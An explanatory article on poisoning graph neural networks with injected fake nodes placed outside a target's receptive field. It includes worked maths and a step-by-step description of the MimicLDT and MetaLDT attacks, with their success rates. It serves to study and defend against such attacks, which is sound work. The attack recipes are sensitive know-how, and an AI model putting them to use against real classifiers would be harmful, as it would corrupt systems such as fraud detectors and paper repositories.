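# Detecting graph poisoning when the injected nodes sit far from the target

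## Graph neural networks, poisoning and the receptive field

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a graph neural network (GNN) is a model that makes predictions about nodes from their own data and their connections. People use GNNs to sort papers by topic, recommend products and catch fraudulent accounts. In graph poisoning, an attacker alters the graph before training so that the model learns the wrong thing. The easiest alteration is often to add fake nodes. A fake node can corrupt a prediction from outside the part of the graph that the model uses to make it, so a defender who reacts naturally to a suspicious prediction by checking the nodes around it may not find the cause there.

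The example throughout is a citation network, in which each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and each paper's features record which words it contains. A repository wants to file every paper under a topic. It has topic labels for a few papers, some supplied by the papers' own authors. An attacker can upload fake papers and wants the repository to file one particular paper, the target node, under the wrong topic.

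### Learning from a few labels

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, set up the version of this task that most later work copies. Their Cora dataset has 2,708 papers in seven topics, and they train on 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all. For Pubmed, with 19,717 papers in three topics, the same rule gives 60 labels. Training adjusts the model's weights to make this loss small:

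$$L = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,c_v}$$

Here $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $c_v$ is the label of node $v$, and $Z_{v,c_v}$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. Unlabelled papers have no term in the sum, but their words and citations still affect it through their neighbours.

The edges help because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. This tendency of connected nodes to share features or classes is called homophily. Kipf and Welling compared their graph model with an ordinary neural network that used the words and ignored the citations. The graph model reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora, against 55.1% for the ordinary network, 70.3% against 46.5% on Citeseer (3,327 papers, six topics), and 79.0% against 71.4% on Pubmed. Many defences also rely on homophily. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes defences as cleaning the graph's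 structure or relying on it less, for instance by giving less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

### One layer, and then several

A GNN works by message passing. In each layer, every node replaces its current representation (a list of numbers, at first just its features) with a blend of its own and its neighbours' representations. The simplest blend is an average. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, write one such layer as

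$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k)} \cdot \mathrm{mean}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}\}\right)$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $W^{(k)}$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling differs only in how it weighs the messages:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, W^{(k)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

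with $d_u$ the number of $u$'s neighbours plus one, for $u$ itself. A paper with hundreds of citations therefore sends each neighbour a fainter message than a paper with three. In both formulas every node in the graph shares the same $W^{(k)}$. There is no separate set of weights for the target.

In a chain of four papers, the target T cites A, A cites B, and a fake paper X cites B. Messages run both ways because Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of citations. Each paper has a single feature, 0 for the three real ones and 18 for X. Each layer replaces a paper's value with the plain average of its own value and its neighbors' values, leaving out the weights and the nonlinearity. After one layer, B holds (0 + 0 + 18)/3 = 6, while A and T still hold 0. After two layers, A holds 2 and T still holds 0. X first affects T at the third layer, when T's value becomes (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

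In a graph neural network with k layers, a node's features travel at most k edges, or hops. The receptive field of a prediction is the set of nodes whose features can affect it. *AGL* (2020), which describes an industrial system for graph learning, includes a proof that the k-hop neighbourhood of a node contains all the information a k-layer model needs to compute its output there. An injected node three hops from the target is therefore remote, meaning outside the receptive field, in a two-layer model but not in a three-layer one.

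The GCN is a slight exception because the weight of a message depends on the degrees of both sender and receiver. X's features cannot reach T in two layers, but X's edge raises $d_B$ from 2 to 3, which shrinks the weight of B's message to A by about 18%. T's prediction can therefore move slightly even with the model's weights held fixed. This does not happen with plain averaging, where the weight of a message depends only on the receiver's neighbours. In a k-layer GCN, the direct effect of an added node (the change it causes through message passing alone) is exactly zero only if the node is at least k + 2 hops from the target.

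In the example, the signal also fades from 18 to 1 on its way to T. *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2025) gives evidence that contributions generally decay with distance, even within the k-hop range.

Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, measured the boundary directly. Despite the title, the attack left the trained weights alone. It altered the features of one existing node at a chosen distance from the target, with no limit on the size of the change. Against a two-layer GCN trained on Cora-ML, a version of Cora, the attack succeeded in 100% of attempts from one hop away, 92% from two hops and none from three. Adding a third layer to the model raised the three-hop success rate to 54%. On Citeseer, the success rate against the two-layer model was 8% at three hops. By the formula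 it should be zero, and Takahashi does not explain the difference.

In principle, a GNN with enough layers can include the whole graph in each node's receptive field. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that the number of layers needed is the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps separating any two nodes. But Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers and found plain GCNs hard to train beyond seven, so receptive fields tend to be small relative to the graph. *Sparse Decomposition of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports average neighbourhood sizes, estimated from 1,000 randomly chosen nodes, for the three datasets above and for ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network with 40 topics. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

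| Dataset | Nodes | Average number within two hops | Average number within three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 37 (1.4%) | 128 (4.7%) |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 16 (0.5%) | 44 (1.3%) |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 61 (0.3%) | 395 (2.0%) |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 3,727 (2.2%) | 18,471 (10.9%) |

For a typical target, about 98% or more of the graph lies outside a two-layer model's receptive field, so an attacker has many places to inject nodes outside it.

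### What the attacker changes, and when

Everything in the last few paragraphs held the weights fixed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, put the alternative into one line. Let $G$ be the clean graph and $\hat{G}$ the attacked one. The attacker picks $\hat{G}$ to make the model $f_{\theta^*}$ misclassify the target in $\hat{G}$, where the weights come from

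$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(G'))$$

If $G' = G$, the model is trained on clean data and attacked afterwards, which is evasion. If $G' = \hat{G}$, the model is trained on the attacked graph, which is poisoning. Under evasion, distance protects the target from a remote node except for the small degree leak. Under poisoning, the remote node can also affect the target by changing $\theta^*$, which the target shares with every other node.

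Poisoning is also the more natural setting for a single graph like the repository's. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) observe that node classification is usually transductive. The papers to be classified by topic are already in the graph during training, so changing the graph means retraining the model on the changed data. The assumption of fixed weights fits better when a previously trained model has to classify new nodes, the inductive use for which Hamilton and colleagues designed their method.

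Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack is directed at particular nodes, like the one paper in the example, while an untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy across the graph. Zügner and colleagues separate direct attacks, which alter the target itself, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes. Influencers can still be close to the target. In their experiments, Zügner and colleagues drew the five influencers at random from the target's neighbourhood.

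Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. Many of the early ones add or delete edges between existing nodes or change those nodes' features. This takes permissions an outsider seldom has, as *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) notes. Node injection adds new nodes and leaves the existing nodes and the edges between them unchanged. In *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the example of Facebook, where changing real friendships means breaking into accounts or the database, or persuading members to make the changes, while anyone can open a fake profile. The attacker still has to get real members to link to the fake profiles. In a citation network, the attacker doesn't need this cooperation, since a new paper can cite any existing one.

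Sun and colleagues' attack is untargeted, but it defines the attacker capabilities relevant here. The attacker chooses each fake node's edges and label, and the label joins the training set. In the running example, the attacker writes the fake paper's text, picks its references and, if the repository accepts authors' tags unchecked, picks its topic. Uploading one such paper to Cora makes it one of 141 labelled nodes. A budget limits the number of fake nodes and edges. The attacker's knowledge varies by study, from everything, including the model's weights (white-box), to just the graph and the model's answers to queries (black-box).

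The defender gets the graph as it stands after the upload, with every paper's text, citations and label, and the model trained on this data. In the general case, the defender has no earlier clean copy of the graph for comparison and doesn't know how many papers are fake or which paper is the target. Not knowing the target is a serious problem with remote attacks, because a defender who knew it could at least investigate what had changed its prediction.

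### Three things that pass for defence

If the makers of a defence installed in the repository report that it works, they may mean that it flags the fake paper, that it cuts or down-weights a suspicious citation, or only that the target is still assigned the right topic, without anyone learning what was fake. The main question here is whether a defender can flag the injected node, but most papers on defence measure whether predictions stay correct.

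Flagging fake nodes has its own performance measures. The detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of fake nodes that the detector catches, the false positive rate is the share of genuine nodes it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged nodes that are fake. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (2022) reports that standard outlier detectors caught almost all the nodes injected by one leading attack, and still caught 91% after the attacker added a constraint meant to hide them. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) reports detection and false positive rates for a detector that learns from a pool of nodes presumed legitimate. On the XBlock dataset, it caught 80.5% of fake nodes that camouflage their connections, at a false positive rate of 4.6%. When fraudulent nodes made up 10% of the supposedly clean pool, the detection rate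 fell to 39.0%.

When fakes are rare, a false positive rate of 4.6% means that most of the flagged papers are genuine. On a graph the size of Cora with ten fake papers, a detector with those rates would flag eight of the fakes and about 125 genuine papers.

The same measures apply to detecting adversarial edges, but they count edges instead of nodes. *Graph Agent Network* (2023) reports finding 83% of the adversarial edges that an untargeted poisoning attack had added to Cora, while wrongly flagging 0.87% of normal ones. An adversarial edge can connect two genuine papers, so a method can score well on edges without identifying any fake node.

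The measures of correct prediction are accuracy under attack and the attack success rate, which in a targeted attack is the share of targets that the attacker gets misclassified. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) scores seven of the most popular defences, which alter the graph, the architecture or the training, by accuracy under attack. Against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, all seven did worse than their developers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended GCN. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) still measures accuracy, on clean and on poisoned training data, and leaves out of its comparison any method that cleans the data before training.

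A defence can protect a model from poisoning without detecting every poisoned node. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) deals with attackers who plant a trigger pattern in the training graph so that the model later assigns any node carrying it to a class of their choosing. The defence always found more than 80% of the poisoned nodes, with precision above 90%. The attack success rate fell close to zero even where the defence missed more than a tenth of the poisoned nodes and left them in the graph.

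Accuracy averaged over a whole test set can also hide a targeted attack. Kipf and Welling's test set for Cora holds 1,000 papers. If an attacker makes the model misclassify one paper it would otherwise have classified correctly, accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point, well within the variation between training runs.

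## How a node outside the receptive field can change a prediction

A fake paper can affect the target through message passing, where its distance from the target matters a great deal, or through the weights that all papers share, where distance hardly matters.

### Splitting the effect in two

Let $s(G, \theta)$ be the target's score when a model with weights $\theta$ runs on the graph $G$. With two topics, a positive score means one topic and a negative score the other. The attack turns $G$ into $\hat{G}$, and retraining turns $\theta$ into $\hat{\theta}$. The whole change in the score is then

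$$s(\hat{G}, \hat{\theta}) - s(G, \theta) = \big[s(\hat{G}, \theta) - s(G, \theta)\big] + \big[s(\hat{G}, \hat{\theta}) - s(\hat{G}, \theta)\big]$$

The first bracket is the direct effect of adding the fake paper to the graph while keeping the old weights. The second is the paper's effect through training, measured by replacing the old weights with the new ones while the fake paper stays in the graph. The split is exact for any model because the term $s(\hat{G}, \theta)$ cancels.

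Calculus gives the same split for small changes. If $\varepsilon$ phases the fake node in, from absent at 0 to fully present at 1, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{ds}{d\varepsilon} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial \varepsilon} + \frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} \cdot \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}$$

with the direct effect first and the effect through training second. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, built a poisoning attack on this two-term gradient. They wrote training out as a series of gradient steps and differentiated through all of them, so that the second term accumulates the graph's effect on each successive set of weights. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, derived the same two terms for adding or deleting a single edge.

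Researchers have sometimes dropped one of the two terms to save work. Zügner and Günnemann also tried an attack that needs less computation because it treats the trained weights as if they did not depend on the graph, as their 2018 targeted attack had done. Heo and colleagues criticise earlier influence methods for the opposite omission, which is to count the shift in the weights but ignore the change in message passing. A remote node affects the target's prediction only through the weights, so the first shortcut misses its entire effect, while the second misses none of it. An attacker who used the first shortcut to place a fake node against one target would compute a gradient of zero for every remote position, and so would never pick one.

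By definition, a fake node outside the receptive field has zero effect on the prediction, apart from a small leak through node degrees in a GCN. Its new edges can't bring other distant papers into the receptive field either, because any path through the fake node is longer than the path to the fake node itself. The analysis in *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), which presents an injection attack on GNNs that use language models to process each node's text, bounds the shift in prediction only for nodes within two hops of the injected node.

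### When a fake node can move the weights

Training minimises a loss with one term per labelled node, so a fake node can change the weights only by changing that loss. It does this if it is labelled, which adds a term, or if it lies in the receptive field of a labelled node, which changes that node's representation and therefore its term. Otherwise, the loss is the same function of the weights as before, and training from the same starting point produces the same weights.

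Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, put both cases into one formula for simple graph convolution (SGC), which is a GCN without the nonlinear functions between layers. They estimated what removing a node does to the weights. Turned round to describe adding a node $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} - \theta \approx -H^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{1}[x \in V_L]\, \nabla \ell(z_x, y_x) + \sum_{v \in V_L} \big(\nabla \ell(z'_v, y_v) - \nabla \ell(z_v, y_v)\big)\Big)$$

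Here $\ell$ is the loss on one node, $\nabla$ its gradient with respect to the weights, and $z_v$ and $z'_v$ are the representations of $v$ before and after the addition. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how strongly the existing data constrain the weights. The first term appears only if $x$ has a label. The sum runs over the genuine labelled nodes and is zero unless $x$ changes the representation of at least one of them. The formula has no term for the target.

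Comparing a GNN with a model that has no message passing isolates the first case. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) covers attackers who can alter only unlabelled nodes. These attackers could affect a GNN but not an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges, since that network's training never uses an unlabelled node.

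In a two-layer model, the words of an unlabelled fake paper can enter the training loss only if the fake is within two hops of a labelled paper. On Pubmed, the 60 training papers have on average about 61 papers each within that distance. Together these make up at most about 3,700 of the 19,717 papers, under a fifth of the graph, so a fake attached at random would usually fall outside. An attacker who chooses the citations can put a fake within reach with a single citation to a labelled paper. Proximity to labelled nodes also matters for attacks that rewire existing edges. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that gradient-based poisoning attacks make most of their changes around the training nodes, and Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, also found that such attacks are biased towards these nodes.

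"Labelled" here covers more than the original training set. Many training procedures stop when performance on a second set of labelled nodes no longer improves. *Predict then Propagate* (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) used 500 nodes for this purpose in experiments on a model described below, several times the number in the training set on most of its graphs. A fake paper near one of those nodes can change when training stops, and therefore the final weights, without affecting the training loss. Self-training provides another route, because it turns the model's most confident predictions into new training labels, so an unlabelled fake may acquire a label from the model.

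A fake that meets the condition can change the target's prediction, but the effect may be negligible. If the model already predicts a labelled fake's label with confidence, that fake adds a gradient close to zero. The weights may also shift in a direction that doesn't change the target's score. In a real GNN, two training runs on identical data end with different weights if their initial random weights differ, so measuring a fake's effect by retraining requires fixing the initial weights or averaging over many initializations.

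### A flipped prediction with no path to the target

The smallest case that shows the effect has two labelled papers and a linear model. Let $z$ stand for a paper's aggregated features, meaning its features after message passing has averaged in its neighbours'. Paper $a$ has $z = (1, 0)$ and the label +1. Paper $b$ has $z = (0, 1)$ and the label −1. The target has $z = (0.6, 0.4)$ and no label. The score is $w \cdot z$, without an intercept, and training picks the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

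$$\sum_{v \in V_L} (w \cdot z_v - y_v)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

This is ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$. Its closed-form solution is $w = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top y$, where the rows of $Z$ are the labelled papers' aggregated features. *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses the same solution as a stand-in for a two-layer GCN when designing attacks, because the linear version performs about as well as the GCN across datasets.

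On the clean data, $Z^\top Z + I$ is twice the identity matrix and $Z^\top y = (1, -1)$, so $w = (0.5, -0.5)$. The target scores $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = +0.10$ and gets topic +1.

Now the attacker uploads a paper that cites nothing and that nothing cites. It has no neighbours to average with, so its aggregated features are simply its own, and the attacker can set them exactly. The attacker chooses $(0.6, 0.4)$ and the label −1. The two ingredients of the solution become

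$$Z^\top Z + I = \begin{pmatrix} 2.36 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 2.16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ -1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is 5.04, and the new weights are $(1.2, -3.4)/5.04 = (0.238, -0.675)$. The target's score is now $0.6 \times 0.238 - 0.4 \times 0.675 = -0.127$, so its predicted topic is −1.

No path connects the fake paper to the target, so its direct effect is exactly zero and the whole change of −0.227 comes through training. A defender who inspects the target's neighbourhood finds the same papers, words and citations as before the attack, and nothing there would prompt an edit to the target's edges. The defender can't edit the fake paper's edges either, because it has none.

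For a single added paper with aggregated features $z$ and label $y$, the algebra reduces to one line, where $t$ is the target's aggregated features and $w$ the old weights:

$$\text{change in the target's score} = \frac{(t \cdot z)\,(y - w \cdot z)}{2 + \lVert z \rVert^2}$$

The change grows with the overlap between the fake and the target, $t \cdot z$, and with how wrong the old model is about the fake's label, $y - w \cdot z$. The number of hops between them plays no part. Trying a few fakes in the formula gives:

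| Fake paper's features | Label | Target's new score |
|---|---|---|
| (no fake) | | +0.100 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −1 | −0.127 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | −0.200 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | +0.033 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | +1 | +0.286 |

A mislabelled copy of paper $a$ does more damage than a copy of the target, because it cancels the one genuine label that supported the right topic. A defender who knew the target and searched the whole repository for near-duplicates of it would miss that fake.

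One fake is enough here because there are only two genuine labels. With 20 copies each of $a$ and $b$, as in the usual benchmark of 20 labels per class, the attacker needs eight copies of the target, or five mislabelled copies of $a$. These counts are a poor guide to any actual graph, because real labelled papers differ from one another and a target may sit closer to the boundary, but the number of fakes needed does rise with the number of clean labels. Flipping a label affects predictions only through training, since labels do not take part in message passing. Lingam and colleagues tried every possible single flip on a tiny version of Cora-ML and found one that cut a GCN's test accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%.

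Klicpera and colleagues kept only the largest connected component of each graph as routine preparation, which would delete the isolated paper. The attacker can prevent this by adding one citation. Suppose a one-layer model takes plain averages and the fake cites an unlabelled paper with features $(0.5, 0.5)$, far from the target and from every label. If the attacker gives the fake features $(0.7, 0.3)$, they average with its neighbour's to $(0.6, 0.4)$, and training produces the same weights as before.

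### The same result for nonlinear models

A real GCN has nonlinear functions between its layers and no closed solution. For very wide networks, though, theory supplies something close to one. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, build on the result that a sufficiently wide GNN, trained with a particular loss, gives the same predictions as a simpler classifier whose score for a target $t$ is

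$$p_t = \sum_{i \in V_L} y_i\, c_i\, Q_{ti}$$

Training sets the coefficients $c_i$, which are zero or positive. $Q_{ti}$ is the neural tangent kernel, the average over random starting weights of the dot product between the gradients of the two nodes' outputs. It measures how much a training step that raises node $i$'s score also raises the target's. The sum includes every labelled node, wherever it is in the graph. The match is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the gap shrinks as width grows.

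A node's position affects $Q_{ti}$ only through the features that message passing has mixed into its own. For SGC with two rounds of aggregation, the formulas in Gosch and colleagues reduce to $Q_{ti} = 2\, z_t \cdot z_i$, the overlap from the worked example. A GCN with the usual nonlinearity is more exposed, because even dissimilar papers have a positive kernel value. For two isolated papers with feature vectors of length 1, the value is 2 if the vectors are identical and $1/\pi$, about 0.32, if the papers have no word in common. A labelled fake with a nonzero coefficient therefore at least slightly shifts the score of a paper it does not resemble.

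### The extra hop in a GCN

In the earlier chain T–A–B–X, the GCN's degree factors let the fake X slightly affect T from just outside a two-layer model's receptive field. Leaving out the learned weights and the nonlinearity, B's features reach T after two layers with the weight

$$\frac{1}{d_A \sqrt{d_T\, d_B}}$$

*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows that a longer path's weight is divided by the degree of each paper in the middle and by the square root of the degree of the paper at each end. X alone cuts B's contribution by the 18% given earlier. Ten fake papers attached to B would raise $d_B$ from 2 to 12 and cut B's contribution by 59%.

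A node k + 1 hops away can therefore directly affect the prediction only by reducing the weight of genuine papers at the edge of the receptive field. This matters when the target's correct classification depends on one of those papers.

The leak also lets more distant nodes affect the model's weights. Chen and colleagues note that after an edge is removed, gradients need recomputing for nodes up to k + 1 hops away, so an unlabelled fake node at that distance from a labelled paper can disturb training. The leak does not explain the occasional successes that Takahashi recorded at three hops against a two-layer model on Citeseer, because that attack changed features but no edges or degrees.

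### What more layers do to the defender's view

A defender who doubts the target's predicted topic can list the papers in its receptive field and check them. Each layer added to the model makes the list longer, and on Pubmed a third layer makes it more than six times as long. Klicpera and colleagues report average shortest paths of 5.3 hops on Cora-ML, 6.3 on Pubmed and 9.3 on Citeseer, so a model with six or seven layers spans the average distance between two papers in Cora-ML and Pubmed.

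The receptive field grows faster around some nodes than others. Xu and colleagues traced random walks on a social network with a dense core and sparse, tree-like outskirts. A walk that started in the core could soon end almost anywhere in the graph, while one that started in the outskirts had very few possible endpoints until it reached the core after five steps, when the number rose quickly. With the same model, a defender may therefore have to check only a handful of papers when the target is obscure, but most of the repository when it is well cited.

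Being on the list is weak grounds for suspicion, because each paper's contribution shrinks as the list grows. Xu and colleagues prove that in a k-layer GCN with plain averaging, the expected share of the influence on one node that comes from another equals the probability that a k-step random walk from the first ends at the second. The proof assumes that every path through the network's nonlinear units is equally likely to be active. In the chain, a walk from T to X must step to A (probability 1/2), then B (1/3), then X (1/3), so its probability is 1/18. This is why X's value of 18 reached T as 1 after three layers.

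| Model, with plain averaging | T's own share | A | B | X (fake, three hops away) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 41.7% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 3 layers | 34.7% | 40.3% | 19.4% | 5.6% |
| Unlimited layers | 20.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| PageRank-style, α = 0.1 | 35.6% | 31.9% | 21.0% | 11.5% |

With unlimited layers, a paper's share depends only on how many neighbours it has, and T's own words count for no more than the fake's. In a chain of four, X's share is a fifth of the total. On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, the share of a fake with one citation is about 0.01%. At that depth, every paper's representation draws on the whole graph in the same proportions. This is called oversmoothing, and it ruins the model's ability to tell topics apart, so nobody would run a plain GCN that deep.

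Two recent measures describe how far away the nodes a model uses are, as opposed to how far it can reach. *Reachability is not enough* (2026) defines a distance profile, the fraction of measured influence that comes from nodes exactly r hops away. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) averages the nodes' distances, weighted by influence, to get a single range. In the three-layer row above, T's range is 0.96 hops, although the model can reach three. Both measures are computed from gradients or perturbations of a trained model with its weights fixed, so they capture only the direct effect. The isolated paper that flipped the target's topic would contribute zero to each.

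### PageRank-style propagation

Some models reach much further without stacking layers. The best known is APPNP, which Klicpera and colleagues designed to get round oversmoothing. A neural network first makes a prediction $H$ for each node from that node's own features, and the model then spreads the predictions over the graph:

$$Z^{(0)} = H, \qquad Z^{(k+1)} = (1 - \alpha)\, \hat{A} Z^{(k)} + \alpha H$$

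$\hat{A}$ is the GCN's normalised matrix of edges. At every step the model mixes a fraction $\alpha$ of the original predictions back in, which preserves information about each node's surroundings however many steps it runs. APPNP is named after personalised PageRank, a version of Google's ranking method in which a random walker keeps jumping back to one starting page. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) notes that the spreading steps contain no learnable parameters. Poisoning can therefore change APPNP's weights only in the network that produces $H$.

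Unrolled without limit, the recursion gives walks of length $i$ the weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^i$. Walks longer than $K$ steps together carry

$$\sum_{i > K} \alpha (1 - \alpha)^i = (1 - \alpha)^{K+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the usual setting, walks longer than two steps carry $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the weight. Klicpera and colleagues stop after ten steps, but this figure stays the same because the tenth step also receives the weight of all longer walks.

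A walk can double back or stay where it is, so a long walk often ends near its start, and less than 73% of a prediction comes from beyond two hops. In the chain, X is the only paper more than two hops from T, and its share under this scheme is 11.5%. That is still about twice its share in a three-layer model, and in a two-layer model its share is zero.

APPNP extends the receptive field from the two hops of a two-layer model to ten. Klicpera and colleagues observe that ten steps matches the greatest distance from any node to the training set in their graphs. An unlabelled fake node attached almost anywhere can therefore change the training loss at least slightly, whereas under a two-layer model most positions on Pubmed were harmless. A fake node in a separate component stays outside the target's receptive field at any depth, but it can still change the model's weights if it has a label.

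### Would a deeper model help the defender?

Widening the receptive field to include a remote fake paper would make only part of its effect easy to measure. The model would then use the paper directly in its prediction, and a defender could measure that contribution with the weights fixed. This takes far less computation than working out how the paper affected training (a later section covers tools for that). But a labelled fake inside the receptive field still changes the weights, and its direct contribution may be a small fraction of the damage.

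Adding layers also lets an attacker reach the target from farther away, as Takahashi found with a third layer. However, dilution limited the success rate to 17% on Cora-ML when the attack came from four hops away against a four-layer model. More general tests also suggest that depth can make GNNs more vulnerable. *Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compares the accuracy of 300 randomly sampled GNN designs on clean and attacked graphs and reports that the deeper ones were more fragile. For GNNs with skip connections, which carry earlier representations past later layers, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that extra depth either made little difference to provable robustness against flipped labels or reduced it.

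The evidence is more favourable for models that use more of the graph than for models with more layers. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, Sabanayagam and colleagues calculated the share of papers that a very wide network would classify correctly no matter which single label an attacker flipped. The share was 79% for APPNP, 53% for the GraphSAGE model of Hamilton and colleagues, and 23% for a network that ignores citations. This is probably because averaging over many neighbours gives papers on the same topic more similar representations, so more correct labels counteract the wrong one. However, the ranking varied between datasets, and using more of the graph became a disadvantage once the attacker could flip many labels.

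Gosch and colleagues found a similar reversal when attackers altered the features of unlabelled papers. A smaller $\alpha$, which spreads predictions further, made APPNP provably more robust to small changes but less robust to large ones, and denser connections had the same effect on a GCN. Neither study injected nodes, but an attacker who writes a fake paper can choose all of its features, which is closer to a large change than a small one.

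A more promising option is to keep propagation out of training. Klicpera and colleagues trained APPNP's neural network on the labelled papers' own features, without message passing, and then spread its predictions over the graph. On most of their datasets, accuracy fell surprisingly little. In a model trained this way, an unlabelled fake cannot affect the weights, because no labelled paper's term in the loss depends on its neighbours. If the repository also checks every label itself, fake papers can no longer do harm through training, and can affect a target only if they are within its propagation range. Klicpera and colleagues measured this variant's accuracy on clean graphs but did not attack it.

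## What experiments show about attacks from a distance

Most of the direct evidence on remote injected nodes comes from one doctoral thesis, *Diagnosing AI Misbehavior* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang built two poisoning attacks that place fake nodes far from a chosen target and tested them on three ordinary GNNs and five defended ones. Both attacks succeeded on most targets, and no defence reliably stopped an attacker who knew it was in use.

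### Poisoning from outside the receptive field

Zhang let the attacker attach fake nodes only to genuine nodes more than k hops from the target, where k is the number of layers in the model. The fakes were therefore at least k + 2 hops from the target, too far to affect it even through the small degree leak in a GCN. The minimum distance was four hops on Cora, where the models had two layers, and five on Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv, where they had three. The attacker also could not edit existing papers or the links between them. Any successful attack on an undefended model must therefore have worked through training.

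The first attack, MetaLDT, adapts Zügner and Günnemann's meta-gradient attack. It alternates between changing one edge of a fake node and making 1,000 small adjustments to the fake nodes' features, differentiating through the training run to work out how each change would affect the target. On Cora, it made a GCN assign the attacker's chosen label to 96% of targets. But it took about 23 hours to produce one poisoned graph, and it ran out of memory on the two larger datasets.

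Zhang then looked at the graphs MetaLDT produced and found a pattern. The fakes tended to link to papers that already had the attacker's chosen label, and the model's internal representation of the target drifted towards its representations of those papers. The second attack, MimicLDT, aims for this outcome directly. Suppose the attacker wants the target filed under Logic:

1. The attacker picks some genuine papers at random that carry the training label Logic and are far from the target. Zhang calls these attack points.
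2. Each attack point gets up to four unlabelled fakes, linked to it and to one another at random.
3. The attacker adjusts the fakes' features until message passing makes the attack points look, to the model, like the target.

Training on this graph teaches the model that papers resembling the target belong under Logic. In symbols, the attacker chooses the fakes' features to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|V_a|}\sum_{a \in V_a} \mathrm{sim}(h_a, h_t) + \beta\, \frac{1}{|V_i|}\sum_{i \in V_i} \cos(x_i, x_{B(i)})$$

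where $V_a$ is the set of attack points, $V_i$ the set of fakes, $h_a$ and $h_t$ the final representations of an attack point and the target, $x_i$ a fake's features and $B(i)$ the attack point it belongs to. The second term keeps each fake similar to the genuine paper it hangs from.

Every label in the poisoned training set is still correct, so checking authors' topic tags would not help here, though it would stop the mislabelled fakes in the earlier worked example. The attack's success still depends heavily on the real papers' labels. When Zhang restricted MetaLDT to adjusting features, with its links fixed in MimicLDT's pattern, it succeeded 79.5% of the time. When Zhang attached the fakes to papers of random topics instead, the rate fell to 22%.

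MimicLDT runs much faster than MetaLDT because it trains a model only once and chooses links at random. It took 43 seconds on Cora and under 12 minutes on ogbn-arxiv. It was limited to 17 attack points and 68 fake nodes on Cora (2.5% of the graph), and to about 450 attack points and 1,800 fake nodes on ogbn-arxiv (1.1%). An attacker would have to upload many fake papers to target a single one.

### How the defences did

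Zhang tested five defences, which later sections examine in detail. GNNGuard and Jaccard GCN remove or down-weight edges between dissimilar nodes. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified (low-rank) approximation. Pro-GNN learns a cleaner graph during training, and Soft Median GDC limits the influence of extreme neighbours when averaging. The undefended models were a GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

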